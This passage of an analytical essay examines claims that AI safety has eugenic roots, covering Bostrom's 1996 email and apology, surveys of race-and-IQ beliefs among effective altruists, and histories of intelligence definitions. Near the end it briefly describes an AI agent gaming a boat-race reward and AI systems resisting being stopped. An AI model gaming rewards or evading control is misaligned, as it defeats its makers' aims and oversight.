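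Bostrom began by completely repudiating the email, which he called disgusting. He called the slur repulsive, said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending the email, and apologised again "unreservedly". He may well have apologised for the slur in 1996, since none of his later messages quoted above defends it. But he also wrote that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", and the "then" is hard to accept. In 1996 he said he thought the sentence was true, and a week later he was still explaining what he meant by it. He may have meant in 2023 that he never felt the contempt the email conveys. If so, he repudiated the tone and left it unclear whether he had also changed his mind about IQ. The Daily Beast report *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* noted that he did not explicitly apologise for what he had written about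 IQ.

He then set out what he called his actual views. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to "disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He listed charities he had supported, including the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network. The second is relevant because iodine deficiency in early life can impair intelligence. This passage gives an environmental explanation for differences in ability. It does not withdraw the claim that black people have a lower average IQ, and could be read as explaining it.

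Bostrom next asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities. He said that this was not his area of expertise, that he had no particular interest in the question, and that he would leave it to people who knew more. He had not mentioned genes in the 1996 email, so its readers did not need an answer. His critics objected mainly that he had raised the question and left it open.

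He also volunteered his opinion of eugenics, presumably because he expected the accusation. Gebru had already been calling longtermism "eugenics under a different name" on Twitter. Bostrom wrote that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and recalled the atrocities that people had justified with it. He pointed out that bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly, to include giving IVF patients access to genetic screening. He said he would favour some of these practices and oppose others, and was broadly "favorable to wide parental choice", including some choices that count as enhancement rather than therapy.

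The position Bostrom takes in his apology is close to the liberal eugenics Agar defended, though Bostrom avoids the name. It is a fair answer to anyone who suspects him of wanting sterilisation laws, but it is less complete as an account of his views, because in 2003 he also wanted governments to subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones. By Wilson's definition, he supports eugenics if he hopes that parents' choices will improve the population, and he did not say in the apology whether he does.

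### Critics and defenders

Torres thinks a good apology shows remorse and an understanding of what was wrong, and includes steps to put things right. By that standard Torres found Bostrom's apology "passive in the extreme", and found it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believes white people are more intelligent. Soon afterwards Bostrom added a remark to his website about distractions that buzz around our ears like "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitoes to be Bostrom's critics, which seems likely.

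Many effective altruists were just as unimpressed with the apology. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, Habiba Banu thought Bostrom had been defensive in dwelling on the email's age and on possible smears. Banu objected more to his discussing race and intelligence, in both the email and the apology, without regard to what people had done with such ideas, including the forced sterilisations in the United States. The acting director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge said publicly that Bostrom should have used the apology to disavow "race science" unequivocally.

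Sandberg defended Bostrom on Twitter, saying the email did not represent Bostrom's views or behaviour in the 25 years they had known each other. He added that it had become "significantly more offensive" as the culture changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been shocking then too. The email supports them, because it shows that Bostrom expected most people to be appalled.

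Cinera, a forum member who had moved to Britain from Nigeria and was training to work in AI safety, made a better defence. In *I support Bostrom*, Cinera wrote that they thought slightly better of Bostrom after the episode, because he had not compromised his "epistemic integrity" by professing more acceptable views than he held. A writer called titotal in effect replied, in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, that people should judge an apology by how well it works as an apology, not by whether its scientific claims are accurate.

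Cinera and titotal could both be right. If Bostrom didn't know whether genes play a role, it would have been dishonest to say that they don't. But he could have apologised honestly to the people he had insulted without bringing the subject up, and he could have said plainly whether he still believed what he wrote in 1996.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who says he has Asperger's, offered another defence in the forum's *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*. He worried that effective altruists were becoming intolerant of people who find it hard to avoid giving offence. Another autistic member replied that discussions of race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious rather than welcome. Others pointed out that Bostrom had known which taboo he was breaking. That seems to defeat Miller's defence in the case of the email, since the whole message was about how people would react.

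In a one-paragraph statement on 12 January, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Habryka, of LessWrong, objected that nobody could tell whether the centre was condemning the email or the apology, and said that the apology seemed quite reasonable to him and many others. He also denied that equality was a core belief of the movement. He wrote that he gave people roughly equal weight because they do not seem to differ much in the ways that matter morally, not because he was committed to equality in principle. He expected any such differences to be small and not to match racist ideas.

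Other members disagreed with him about the principle, arguing that effective altruists do consider one person's well-being as important as another's. A week later Shakeel Hashim, who had posted the statement, apologised for its wording. He explained in the comments on *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* that he had drafted it as a quotation for journalists and meant it to address only the email.

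Votes on the EA Forum were divided. On its *Bostrom apology* page, Banu's criticism has 231 points, Cinera's defence 156, titotal's criticism 151 and the centre's statement 12. These scores are a poor guide to what effective altruists thought. The moderators reported an influx of new accounts that week and warned that people with strong feelings about "human biodiversity" sometimes organise to sway votes.

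### Oxford's investigation and the institute's closure

The University of Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and began an investigation. On 13 January its Faculty of Philosophy said it rejected both the views and the language, but affirmed its members' freedom of speech. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quoted a Black student, Deborah Ogunnoiki, who was terrified that someone who might have taught her "would casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent". She felt the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

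The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. In a passage Bostrom now quotes below his apology, the university told him that it did not regard him as a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. The university had publicly condemned the email, so its judgement deserves some weight. But Bostrom chose the quotation and left part of it out, and what he quotes does not show how the university reached its conclusion or whether it asked him about IQ.

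Eight months later the Future of Humanity Institute closed, but it had been in serious trouble long before the email became public. According to its closing statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Ough describes years of quarrels over paperwork and a senior colleague's 2021 resignation letter that criticised Bostrom's management. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. Cherwell reported that he also spoke of a "pressure to conform".

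The email cannot have caused a freeze that began more than two years before it became public. It may have influenced the decision on contracts, which the faculty made within months of the investigation. In early 2023 an anonymous writer on the EA Forum, who wanted Bostrom to step down as director, predicted that the apology would further damage the institute's relations with the university. That is a reasonable guess, but no document cited here confirms it. Oxford replied to Ough's detailed questions with the same vague statement it had issued about the closure.

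### What the email is evidence of

The email is good evidence that in 1996 Bostrom believed black people were less intelligent on average and enjoyed saying so offensively. It is much weaker evidence that he was a eugenicist, because a belief about average IQ is not a plan to change who is born. It also does little to support the second link, since he attributed his belief to unspecified reading. *The Bell Curve* and the arguments around it are a likelier source than Julian Huxley, who died in 1975.

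Torres says that a single statement should not define a person's life, and treats the email as background to what Bostrom wrote later, which is a better way to use it. In a chapter that Torres dates to 2017, Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". One of the three papers they cited reports that non-white people have more children and lower test scores. Because of the email, Torres also suspects a racial meaning in Bostrom's remark about dysgenic pressures "in some places". VICE's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* also connected the email to the text containing that remark, but reported Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a decline in intelligence might never happen.

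The suspicion is understandable, but Bostrom did not mention race in the dysgenic passage, and citing a paper for one correlation does not mean endorsing the rest of it. He also wrote in "Transhumanist Values" that racism is unacceptable. His writings show a lasting interest in the heredity of intelligence, but they do not show whether he still believes what he wrote about black people in 1996.

The email is weak evidence about the institute, which was founded nine years later, and even weaker evidence about AI safety, which it does not mention. One founder's opinion on race would implicate the field if it had shaped what its researchers argue or whom they welcome. The email does not show that it shaped their arguments, but the concern about who is welcome is real, because a Black student who reads both the email and the apology may reasonably decide to work elsewhere. Reactions in the field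 were mixed, however. The head of a leading research centre on existential risk publicly criticised the apology, while Cinera, who is Black and hoped to join the field, defended it.

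## How common are eugenic and race-and-IQ views in the community?

Bostrom's email shows what one man believed in 1996, but the fourth link is a claim about many people today. It covers two views. One is that races differ genetically in intelligence. The other, which is eugenic in Wilson's sense, is that somebody should improve the population by influencing who is born. A person can hold either view without the other, and most of the available evidence is about the first.

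### What geneticists have said

White Americans score higher on average than Black Americans on IQ tests, though the gap has narrowed. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association reported that nobody knew the cause. It found little direct evidence for cultural explanations and none for a genetic one.

The Genetics Society of America had taken a position twenty years earlier, after a long quarrel among its members. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) reconstructs the quarrel from their letters. In 1975 the society's committee sent all of its roughly 2,600 members a draft saying there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference in intelligence between races. Of the 1,099 who replied, 88% agreed with the scientific section. But some critics objected that there was no convincing evidence for a purely environmental explanation either, and the society's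 president had the draft rewritten. The final version, published in 1976, stated that there was no convincing evidence either way.

Much of the dispute was about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a group that is associated with genetic differences. Even if IQ is highly heritable among white people and among Black people, the gap between the two averages may be entirely environmental. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, who took part in the dispute, gave the example of a gardener who sows seed from one mixed bag in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor. Genes will account for the differences in height within each plot, but the soil will account for the difference in average height between the plots.

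Professional bodies have since spoken more about racism than about IQ. In 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) denounced attempts to link genetics with racial supremacy, and its president, David Nelson, said that genetics does not support claims that one group is superior to another. After a gunman murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, ASHG (2022) condemned the use of genetics to justify white supremacy, without mentioning intelligence. ASHG later examined its own past, and Genetic Literacy Project's *Eugenics, racism and injustice* (2023) describes the resulting report, which covers geneticists' part in eugenics and in spreading racial stereotypes about intelligence.

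Modern genomics hasn't settled the question. On the blog Violent Metaphors, Jennifer Raff and three other scientists explain that geneticists have mostly studied people of European descent, and that the findings are highly unreliable for anyone else. In 2023, a working group of nineteen scholars concluded that genomic comparisons of racial groups need a "compelling justification", according to The Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research*. Researchers would at least have to argue convincingly that their study design could produce a valid answer.

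Someone who says that genes explain the gap is therefore claiming more than geneticists have shown. Saying that the cause is unknown is close to the 1976 resolution, though critics often suspect people who say this of hinting that the cause is genetic.

### Thorstad's series

The most careful critical compilation of these views is by David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work on longtermism at Oxford and now writes the blog Reflective Altruism. He calls human biodiversity the latest version of race science. Thorstad (2024), in *Blog update*, lists four parts of his series on it: an introduction and one part each on the Manifest conferences, the political writer Richard Hanania and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Thorstad has ties to the community he criticises, and a fund that supports a good deal of AI safety work paid for one of his papers criticising arguments about AI risk.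 He thinks human biodiversity plays a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists.

Alexander matters most, because his blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, are probably the most widely read in the rationalist community. Thorstad opens his discussion of Alexander with a leaked private email in which Alexander allegedly discussed human biodiversity. Thorstad asked him whether it was genuine, and he declined to comment. Thorstad reasonably notes that Alexander has never denied writing the email, but that doesn't confirm that he wrote it, and the case should not depend on it.

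According to David Mathers, a long-time reader of Alexander's, this leading rationalist writer gave "moderate probability" to some claims about human biodiversity in a published review of one of Hanania's books. *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)* (Gaensbauer, 2024) shared Thorstad's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Mathers pointed to the review. Alexander's reported statement is much milder than what Bostrom wrote in 1996. Thorstad also credits Alexander with one of the best-known criticisms of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose members often hold racist views.

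### Charles Murray, in context

Critics also cite Alexander's approving mentions of Charles Murray. Thorstad reports that when someone asked Alexander whom he would appoint to high office, he chose Murray as "welfare czar". The question in the original post was what Alexander would do if he woke up as Donald Trump on inauguration day. His cabinet also included Bernie Sanders as labour secretary and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, at the Treasury. He also said he would build Trump's wall because it was a meaningless symbol that would distract the Democrats. Mathers at first saw no significant difference between Thorstad's version and the original, but after reading the whole post he decided it was "sort of a joke but not really", since the names still roughly matched Alexander's opinions.

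An older post, from 2016, suggests that Alexander had Murray's opinions on poverty in mind. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that he had aligned himself with Murray, and noted that Murray had linked race and IQ. But Alexander's post was about poverty. He doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could learn to program, and said that he and Murray both favoured a guaranteed basic income. He also said that neither of them would attribute all class differences to heredity. Neither mention of Murray is good evidence of what Alexander thinks about race. Mathers still believes the newspaper gave readers an accurate overall impression. He may be right, but the evidence would have to come from Alexander's other writing.

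Of Thorstad's criticisms, the one closest to eugenics in the ordinary sense is that Alexander supported Project Prevention, an American charity that pays drug users to be sterilised or use long-term contraception. Thorstad described the charity's plans to work in Haiti as a slide into open eugenics. Commenters on the forum replied that 61% of its 7,833 clients had been white and 21% Black, and that its founder had adopted the children of a drug user and wanted to spare other children the same start in life. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Gaensbauer's post accused Thorstad of presenting an offer of birth control as a plan to sterilise people of colour.

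By Wilson's definition, the founder is not a eugenicist if she only wants to prevent suffering, but a supporter who hoped to reduce the number of people with addicts' genes would be one. Mathers guessed that Thorstad had read Alexander as such a supporter, but nobody in the thread cited a statement of Alexander's motive.

### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Torres and other critics often quote a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead, a philosopher who later directed large grants to longtermist projects, wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", other things being equal.

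Beckstead's reason was economic. He expected saving people in rich countries to have larger effects on later generations because they produce and innovate more. He said nothing about genes or race, and by his reasoning a Nigerian engineer's life would become more important if she moved to Toronto. Other things are also far from equal, since a donor can save a life in a poor country for a small fraction of what it costs in a rich one.

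The passage is still disturbing. Most of the people whose lives Beckstead ranks lower are not white, and he ranks them lower partly because they are poor. A government that followed his reasoning could neglect much the same people as a racist government would. The passage is fair evidence that longtermist arguments can have discriminatory results, but it doesn't show that Beckstead believed in hereditary inferiority or wanted to influence who is born.

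In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that later published the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish newspaper. The institute withdrew the offer before paying anything and said it had learned about the newspaper's politics only after making the offer. By that account, the institute was careless but did not sympathise with the newspaper's politics.

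### The Manifest conferences

Manifest is an annual forecasting conference organised by people from Manifold, a prediction-market company. It takes place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by the organisation behind LessWrong. The dispute over its speakers began in 2023 with Hanania, who had written for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym about a decade earlier. He has disowned those articles.

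Thorstad lists the speakers and guests he objects to, year by year:

| Year | Disputed speakers and guests |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Jonathan Anomaly spoke. The organisers changed Hanania's talk to a book signing after protests. |
| 2024 | Anomaly, Brian Chau, Razib Khan and Stephen Hsu spoke. Hanania was a special guest. |
| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu and a blogger known as Cremieux spoke. |
| 2026 | Khan, Cremieux and Hsu spoke. |

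These people do not all hold the same views. Anomaly wrote "Defending Eugenics", Hsu co-founded a company that tests embryos, and Cremieux writes about group differences in IQ. The neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin hosted an unofficial party after the 2024 conference.

Defenders of the invitations often argue that the critics are the ones who want to exclude people. In one exchange on Jonathan Paulson's Effective Altruism Forum page, people disputed whether a speaker's views can fairly be called "exclusionary beliefs" when the person refusing to associate with him is the one doing the excluding. The argument has some merit, but inviting such a speaker may also keep other people away.

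By 2026 the organisers had heard three years of complaints, so they must have invited these speakers knowingly. The invitations are good evidence of what the organisers tolerate, weaker evidence of what they believe, and even weaker evidence of what the audience believes, since many attendees come to talk about forecasting. Thorstad's list includes only speakers he objects to, so it can't show what share of the programme they made up.

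### Evidence on the other side

The Centre for Effective Altruism quickly condemned Bostrom's words, but an official condemnation is poor evidence of members' opinions. In his reply to Hashim, Habryka wrote that he did not think the centre's statement represented him "or almost anyone else I know" in the movement. He argued that organisations don't have beliefs and usually pretend to have them to avoid responsibility.

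Individual members have also objected, often at length. Mathers wrote that he used to like Alexander's blog a great deal but gradually soured on it over disagreement about race. Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, who left rationalist circles around 2020, quoted a white nationalist who had explained on Alexander's blog that arguments about IQ are useful "entry points" for people who believe in treating everyone equally, because they would reject an open appeal to white identity. Some of the racism in the comments therefore came from people trying to recruit, though other readers put up with them.

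Effective altruists have also spent a great deal of money on keeping poor African children alive, which would be strange for a movement of racists or convinced eugenicists. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that global health received about 44% of the movement's funding in 2019, compared with about 10% for AI risk. Much of the health money pays for malaria nets, medicines and vitamin supplements in sub-Saharan Africa.

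Donations to malaria charities are better evidence of the community's views than a press release because they cost money. But a donor can give to these charities and still believe that races differ genetically in intelligence, and the people who fund malaria nets often don't work on AI.

### What the surveys found

The best available figure comes from a 2020 survey of Alexander's readers, which asked for their opinion of human biodiversity, "eg the belief that races differ genetically in socially relevant ways", on a scale from 1 to 5. Sempere (2023), in *Prevalence of belief in “human biodiversity” amongst self-reported EA respondents*, picked out the respondents who called themselves effective altruists.

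| Opinion | Respondents | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unfavourable) | 174 | 19% |
| 2 | 227 | 25% |
| 3 | 288 | 31% |
| 4 | 175 | 19% |
| 5 (very favourable) | 57 | 6% |

About a quarter were favourable, 44% were unfavourable, and 22 people left the question blank. Sempere gives a total of 993 respondents, but these numbers add up to 943, so he has made a mistake somewhere. If the fifty missing people all answered the question, the favourable share could be between 24% and 29%.

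Sempere also converted the answers into an average credence of 40% by assuming, for example, that a person who chose 4 thought the idea 80% likely. He admits that this isn't very meaningful. A favourable opinion of an idea is different from a probability that it is true, and a person who chose 3 may never have thought about it.

Gaensbauer wrote in a later comment on the forum thread that the vast majority of Alexander's readers among effective altruists and rationalists seem to oppose such views. The survey does not support "vast majority", since fewer than half chose 1 or 2, but it also doesn't suggest a movement united around race science. The effective altruists' average was 2.7, slightly on the unfavourable side. Alexander's readers as a whole had averaged the same in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017).

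The wording probably affected the result. Sempere thinks it made agreement more likely, because "biodiversity" sounds pleasant and "socially relevant ways" sounds harmless. He expects that fewer people would have agreed if the question had asked whether some races are genetically stupider than others. An older LessWrong survey did mention average intelligence, but it too asked for an opinion of "human biodiversity". One reader wrote afterwards that the survey had left them confused about what it would mean for the idea to be false. Another replied that the question was meant to point to a cluster of beliefs, and that a poll can be informative even if the cluster isn't well defined.

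LessWrong's later surveys are too small to help much. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022. Nearly half of the 2022 respondents had also taken Alexander's survey that year, so the two are not independent samples. Alexander's survey is still large. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let him publish their answers.

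In 2019, about 72% of respondents to the regular survey of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre left, and very few on the right. This makes widespread sympathy for the far right unlikely, but it doesn't rule out support for eugenics, since Huxley and Haldane were on the left too. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers about their work, personalities and moral values, but nobody seems to have published a survey that asks AI safety staff about eugenics or about race and IQ.

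Alexander's readers are a poor substitute for people who work on AI safety. Most of them do not work in the field, and plenty of people in the field do not read him. His blog is known for discussing taboo subjects, so the effective altruists who follow it may be unusually tolerant of such discussions, while those who dislike them, as Mathers came to, may stop reading. The field is also much larger now than in 2020. The rate among its staff could be well below a quarter.

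### Why more quotations would not help

Suppose 5,000 people work in AI safety or write regularly about it. A critic's series quoting those who believe in genetic racial differences in intelligence might look much the same whether 2% or 40% of them held that belief. Even 2% would be a hundred people, enough for a very long series, and a critic can only discuss so many people and will naturally choose the famous ones. A search will also find more awkward sentences by Alexander, who has published millions of words, than by a researcher who writes two papers a year.

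A shortage of quotations would not show that the views are rare, either, because people who hold them have a reason to keep quiet, especially if they want a job. Thorstad's catalogue is much more useful for finding out what influential people have said and whom they have invited. Influential people can do harm even if hardly anyone agrees with them.

To measure prevalence, a study would need to draw a random sample from a list of people, such as those who wrote the safety papers that Silva counted and the staff of the main organisations. It would also need a comparison group of other AI researchers to show whether the result was specific to AI safety or common among people who work with computers.

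The Genetics Society's 1975 poll is a good model for a new survey. It asked about the science and its social implications separately, and let members answer that they were insufficiently informed. The new survey should avoid the phrase "human biodiversity" and ask directly whether genes explain part of the gap in average test scores between Black and white Americans. It should also ask whether society ought to encourage more intelligent people to have more children, and whether everyone's interests matter equally. These questions should be separate because an answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. Several of the geneticists, for example, had insisted that equal treatment should not depend on genetic equality.

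Respondents would also need a way to answer honestly without exposing themselves. In one method, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A yes then reveals almost nothing about any one person. About half the sample will say yes because of the coin. If 60% say yes in total, the extra 10% must come from the half who told the truth, so the real rate is about 20%. The coin makes the estimate less precise, but with a thousand respondents the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, small enough to tell 2% from 40%.

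## Does the idea of machine intelligence depend on IQ?

Eugenics could also have influenced AI without passing through transhumanism. Eugenicists did much to turn intelligence into a quantity that people could measure and compare, and AI researchers hope to build machines with a great deal of it. If those researchers adopted the eugenicists' idea of intelligence along with the word, AI safety would have a eugenic inheritance even if Huxley had no influence on the field.

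### Galton, Spearman and the tests

Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* that mental ability is inherited and determines how far people rise, but he had no good way to measure it. His own tests measured things like reaction time and hearing. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, with thirty short tasks such as counting coins and naming parts of the body. He wanted to find children who needed special help at school, not to rank everybody.

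In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. He explained the pattern by a single general factor, which he called *g*. Psychologists estimate it from how scores vary together across many people. In 1912 he and a colleague imagined that the state might one day require a minimum score for the right to vote and to have children.

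*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) recounts how American eugenicists enthusiastically took up intelligence tests. Lewis Terman of Stanford published his revision of Binet's test in 1916 and worried about the "unusually prolific breeding" of people he considered inferior. Carrie Buck, whom Virginia later sterilised, was assigned a mental age of nine on a test of this kind. During the First World War psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank the races. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

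The connection between intelligence testing and eugenics is therefore much better documented than the one between Huxley and the Extropians. It is less clear how much AI researchers inherited from that connection.

### Cave on the history of the word

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that calling someone intelligent is praise as well as description, and that since Aristotle, people in power have used claims about mental ability to justify ruling others. He suggests five ways this history may still affect thinking about AI.

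One of Cave's concerns is that people overrate intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and hard work. He also cites a study that found that academic fields whose members prize brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and Black Americans. People who associate intelligence with mastering nature may expect AI to solve climate change, and so feel less need to change how they live. Commentators worry about lawyers losing their jobs to AI, although poor and marginalised people are more likely to suffer from it.

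Cave's last suggestion, the one most relevant to AI safety, is that people who have absorbed the belief that the cleverer are entitled to rule will naturally fear that cleverer machines will enslave them. Affluent white men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so Cave thinks they have the most to lose. People outside this elite might worry less, which a survey could test. The suggestion may explain why some people find a machine takeover easy to imagine, but it does not explain Norbert Wiener's worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose, which has nothing to do with who deserves to rule.

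Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and he says abandoning the word "intelligence" would be "quixotic".

### The "Sparks" citation

Critics most often cite "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper takes its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted for *The Wall Street Journal* in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*. The statement calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience.

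The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, noticed the source. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a 7 April episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) told listeners to check the citations and linked to a reprint of the statement. Five days later, in *Linda Gottfredson*, Bjarnason (2023) pointed readers to the Southern Poverty Law Center's page about her.

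The source does have a connection to eugenics. Gottfredson's research had received grants from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president, Harry Laughlin, wrote the model for the Virginia law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*. The statement also had less support than its title implies. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, and 52 signed while 48 declined. However, it was more cautious about race than critics suggest, and said there was no definitive answer to why average scores differ.

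Bender and Hanna, in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their 2025 book, write that they told Bubeck about the statement's context, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition. They give him credit for this but do not report why he had chosen the statement. The revised paper defines intelligence informally by reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all of which were on Gottfredson's list. Most people would include these abilities if asked what intelligence involves, so the overlap need not mean, as a critic could say, that the researchers kept the idea and dropped the embarrassing source.

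Bender and Hanna conclude that discussions of intelligence, in people or machines, are "race science all the way down". The citation is weak support for so broad a claim. Bubeck and his colleagues gave GPT-4 problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and law, and its answers would have been the same under any definition. The definition affected only whether they should describe the results as signs of general intelligence. In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer says that the paper "makes some really over-the-top claims". That objection would hold whoever had written the definition. The paper was also a study of what GPT-4 could do, not an argument that AI is dangerous.

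### A psychologist's list of abilities

The critics have a better example in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, so this one does come from AI safety. The paper sets the standard for AGI at the abilities of "a well-educated adult" and divides these into ten parts, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. The ten parts come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists use to design IQ tests.

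Raymond Cattell, the first of the three psychologists in the model's name, was a eugenicist who warned in 1937 that Britain's intelligence was falling because the wrong people were having children. His way of dividing up mental abilities did pass to an AI safety organisation, but his belief that society should influence who has children did not. People who find his politics repellent can still use a list that separates memory from reasoning.

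The borrowing does have drawbacks. A list of human abilities may leave out things that machines can do and people can't, and a single percentage encourages readers to think of AI systems as progressing towards human ability. Hanna and Bender complained on their podcast in December 2025 that the new definition tried to hide a flaw that Gebru and others had pointed out, that AGI is "unscoped technology" and so not a valid engineering goal. They may be right, but their complaint is about engineering and doesn't depend on Cattell's opinions.

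### Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would work for any system at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

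Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that gives the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
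- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.03. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter gave a very low score to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

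Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula scores an agent only on how well it does, so it doesn't rank human beings, use people as the standard or involve heredity. Legg and Hutter considered an IQ-style score and rejected it, because IQ compares a person with other people and the performance of machines keeps changing. They also rejected giving machines human IQ tests. A program could get a respectable score by combining a few tricks for number sequences and word puzzles, and be nearly useless at anything else. They wondered whether a human would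 score much higher on their own measure than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

Legg and Hutter nonetheless began with psychologists. Their survey quotes Binet, Terman and Arthur Jensen, who was notorious for his claims about race and IQ. It also quotes the Gottfredson statement that Microsoft's researchers later removed, which Legg and Hutter thought represented "a fairly mainstream perspective". Critics can fairly say that Legg, a founder of DeepMind, read these people and treated them as authorities.

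But Legg and Hutter derived the formula from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, not from the survey. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice given what it has observed. They dismissed Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", as hardly a definition at all. They also quoted John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of AI and defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals. Without the psychologists, they would still have had the formula, but less evidence that it matched what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

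Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tried to estimate it by testing agents on randomly generated programs. They named the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, after IQ, though it uses no questions from IQ tests.

The measure is also less neutral than Legg and Hutter hoped. The length of the shortest program depends on which simple computer runs it, and changing the computer can change which agent scores higher. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a bad enough choice makes the scores "entirely subjective". The formula doesn't rely on the eugenicists' beliefs about people, but it still puts every agent on a single scale, and the eugenicists also hoped to sum up a mind in one number.

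### The argument without the word

A simple way to find out whether the case for AI risk needs that hope is to restate it without the word "intelligence":

1. Companies train AI systems to do well at tasks that people can score, such as fixing software or winning games.
2. Training encourages whatever raises the score, which may not be what the makers wanted.
3. A system that outperforms people at tasks such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers can do more to achieve an unintended goal, and more to prevent anyone from stopping it.
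4. If systems become this capable before their makers can reliably check or correct what they are pursuing, people may lose control of them.

Engineers have seen what the second step describes. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

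None of these four steps requires *g* or IQ. The third requires one system to be good at several things, but researchers can test each ability separately, without assuming that a system that writes good software will also plan well. The steps may still be wrong, but a critic would have to show that from how AI systems behave.

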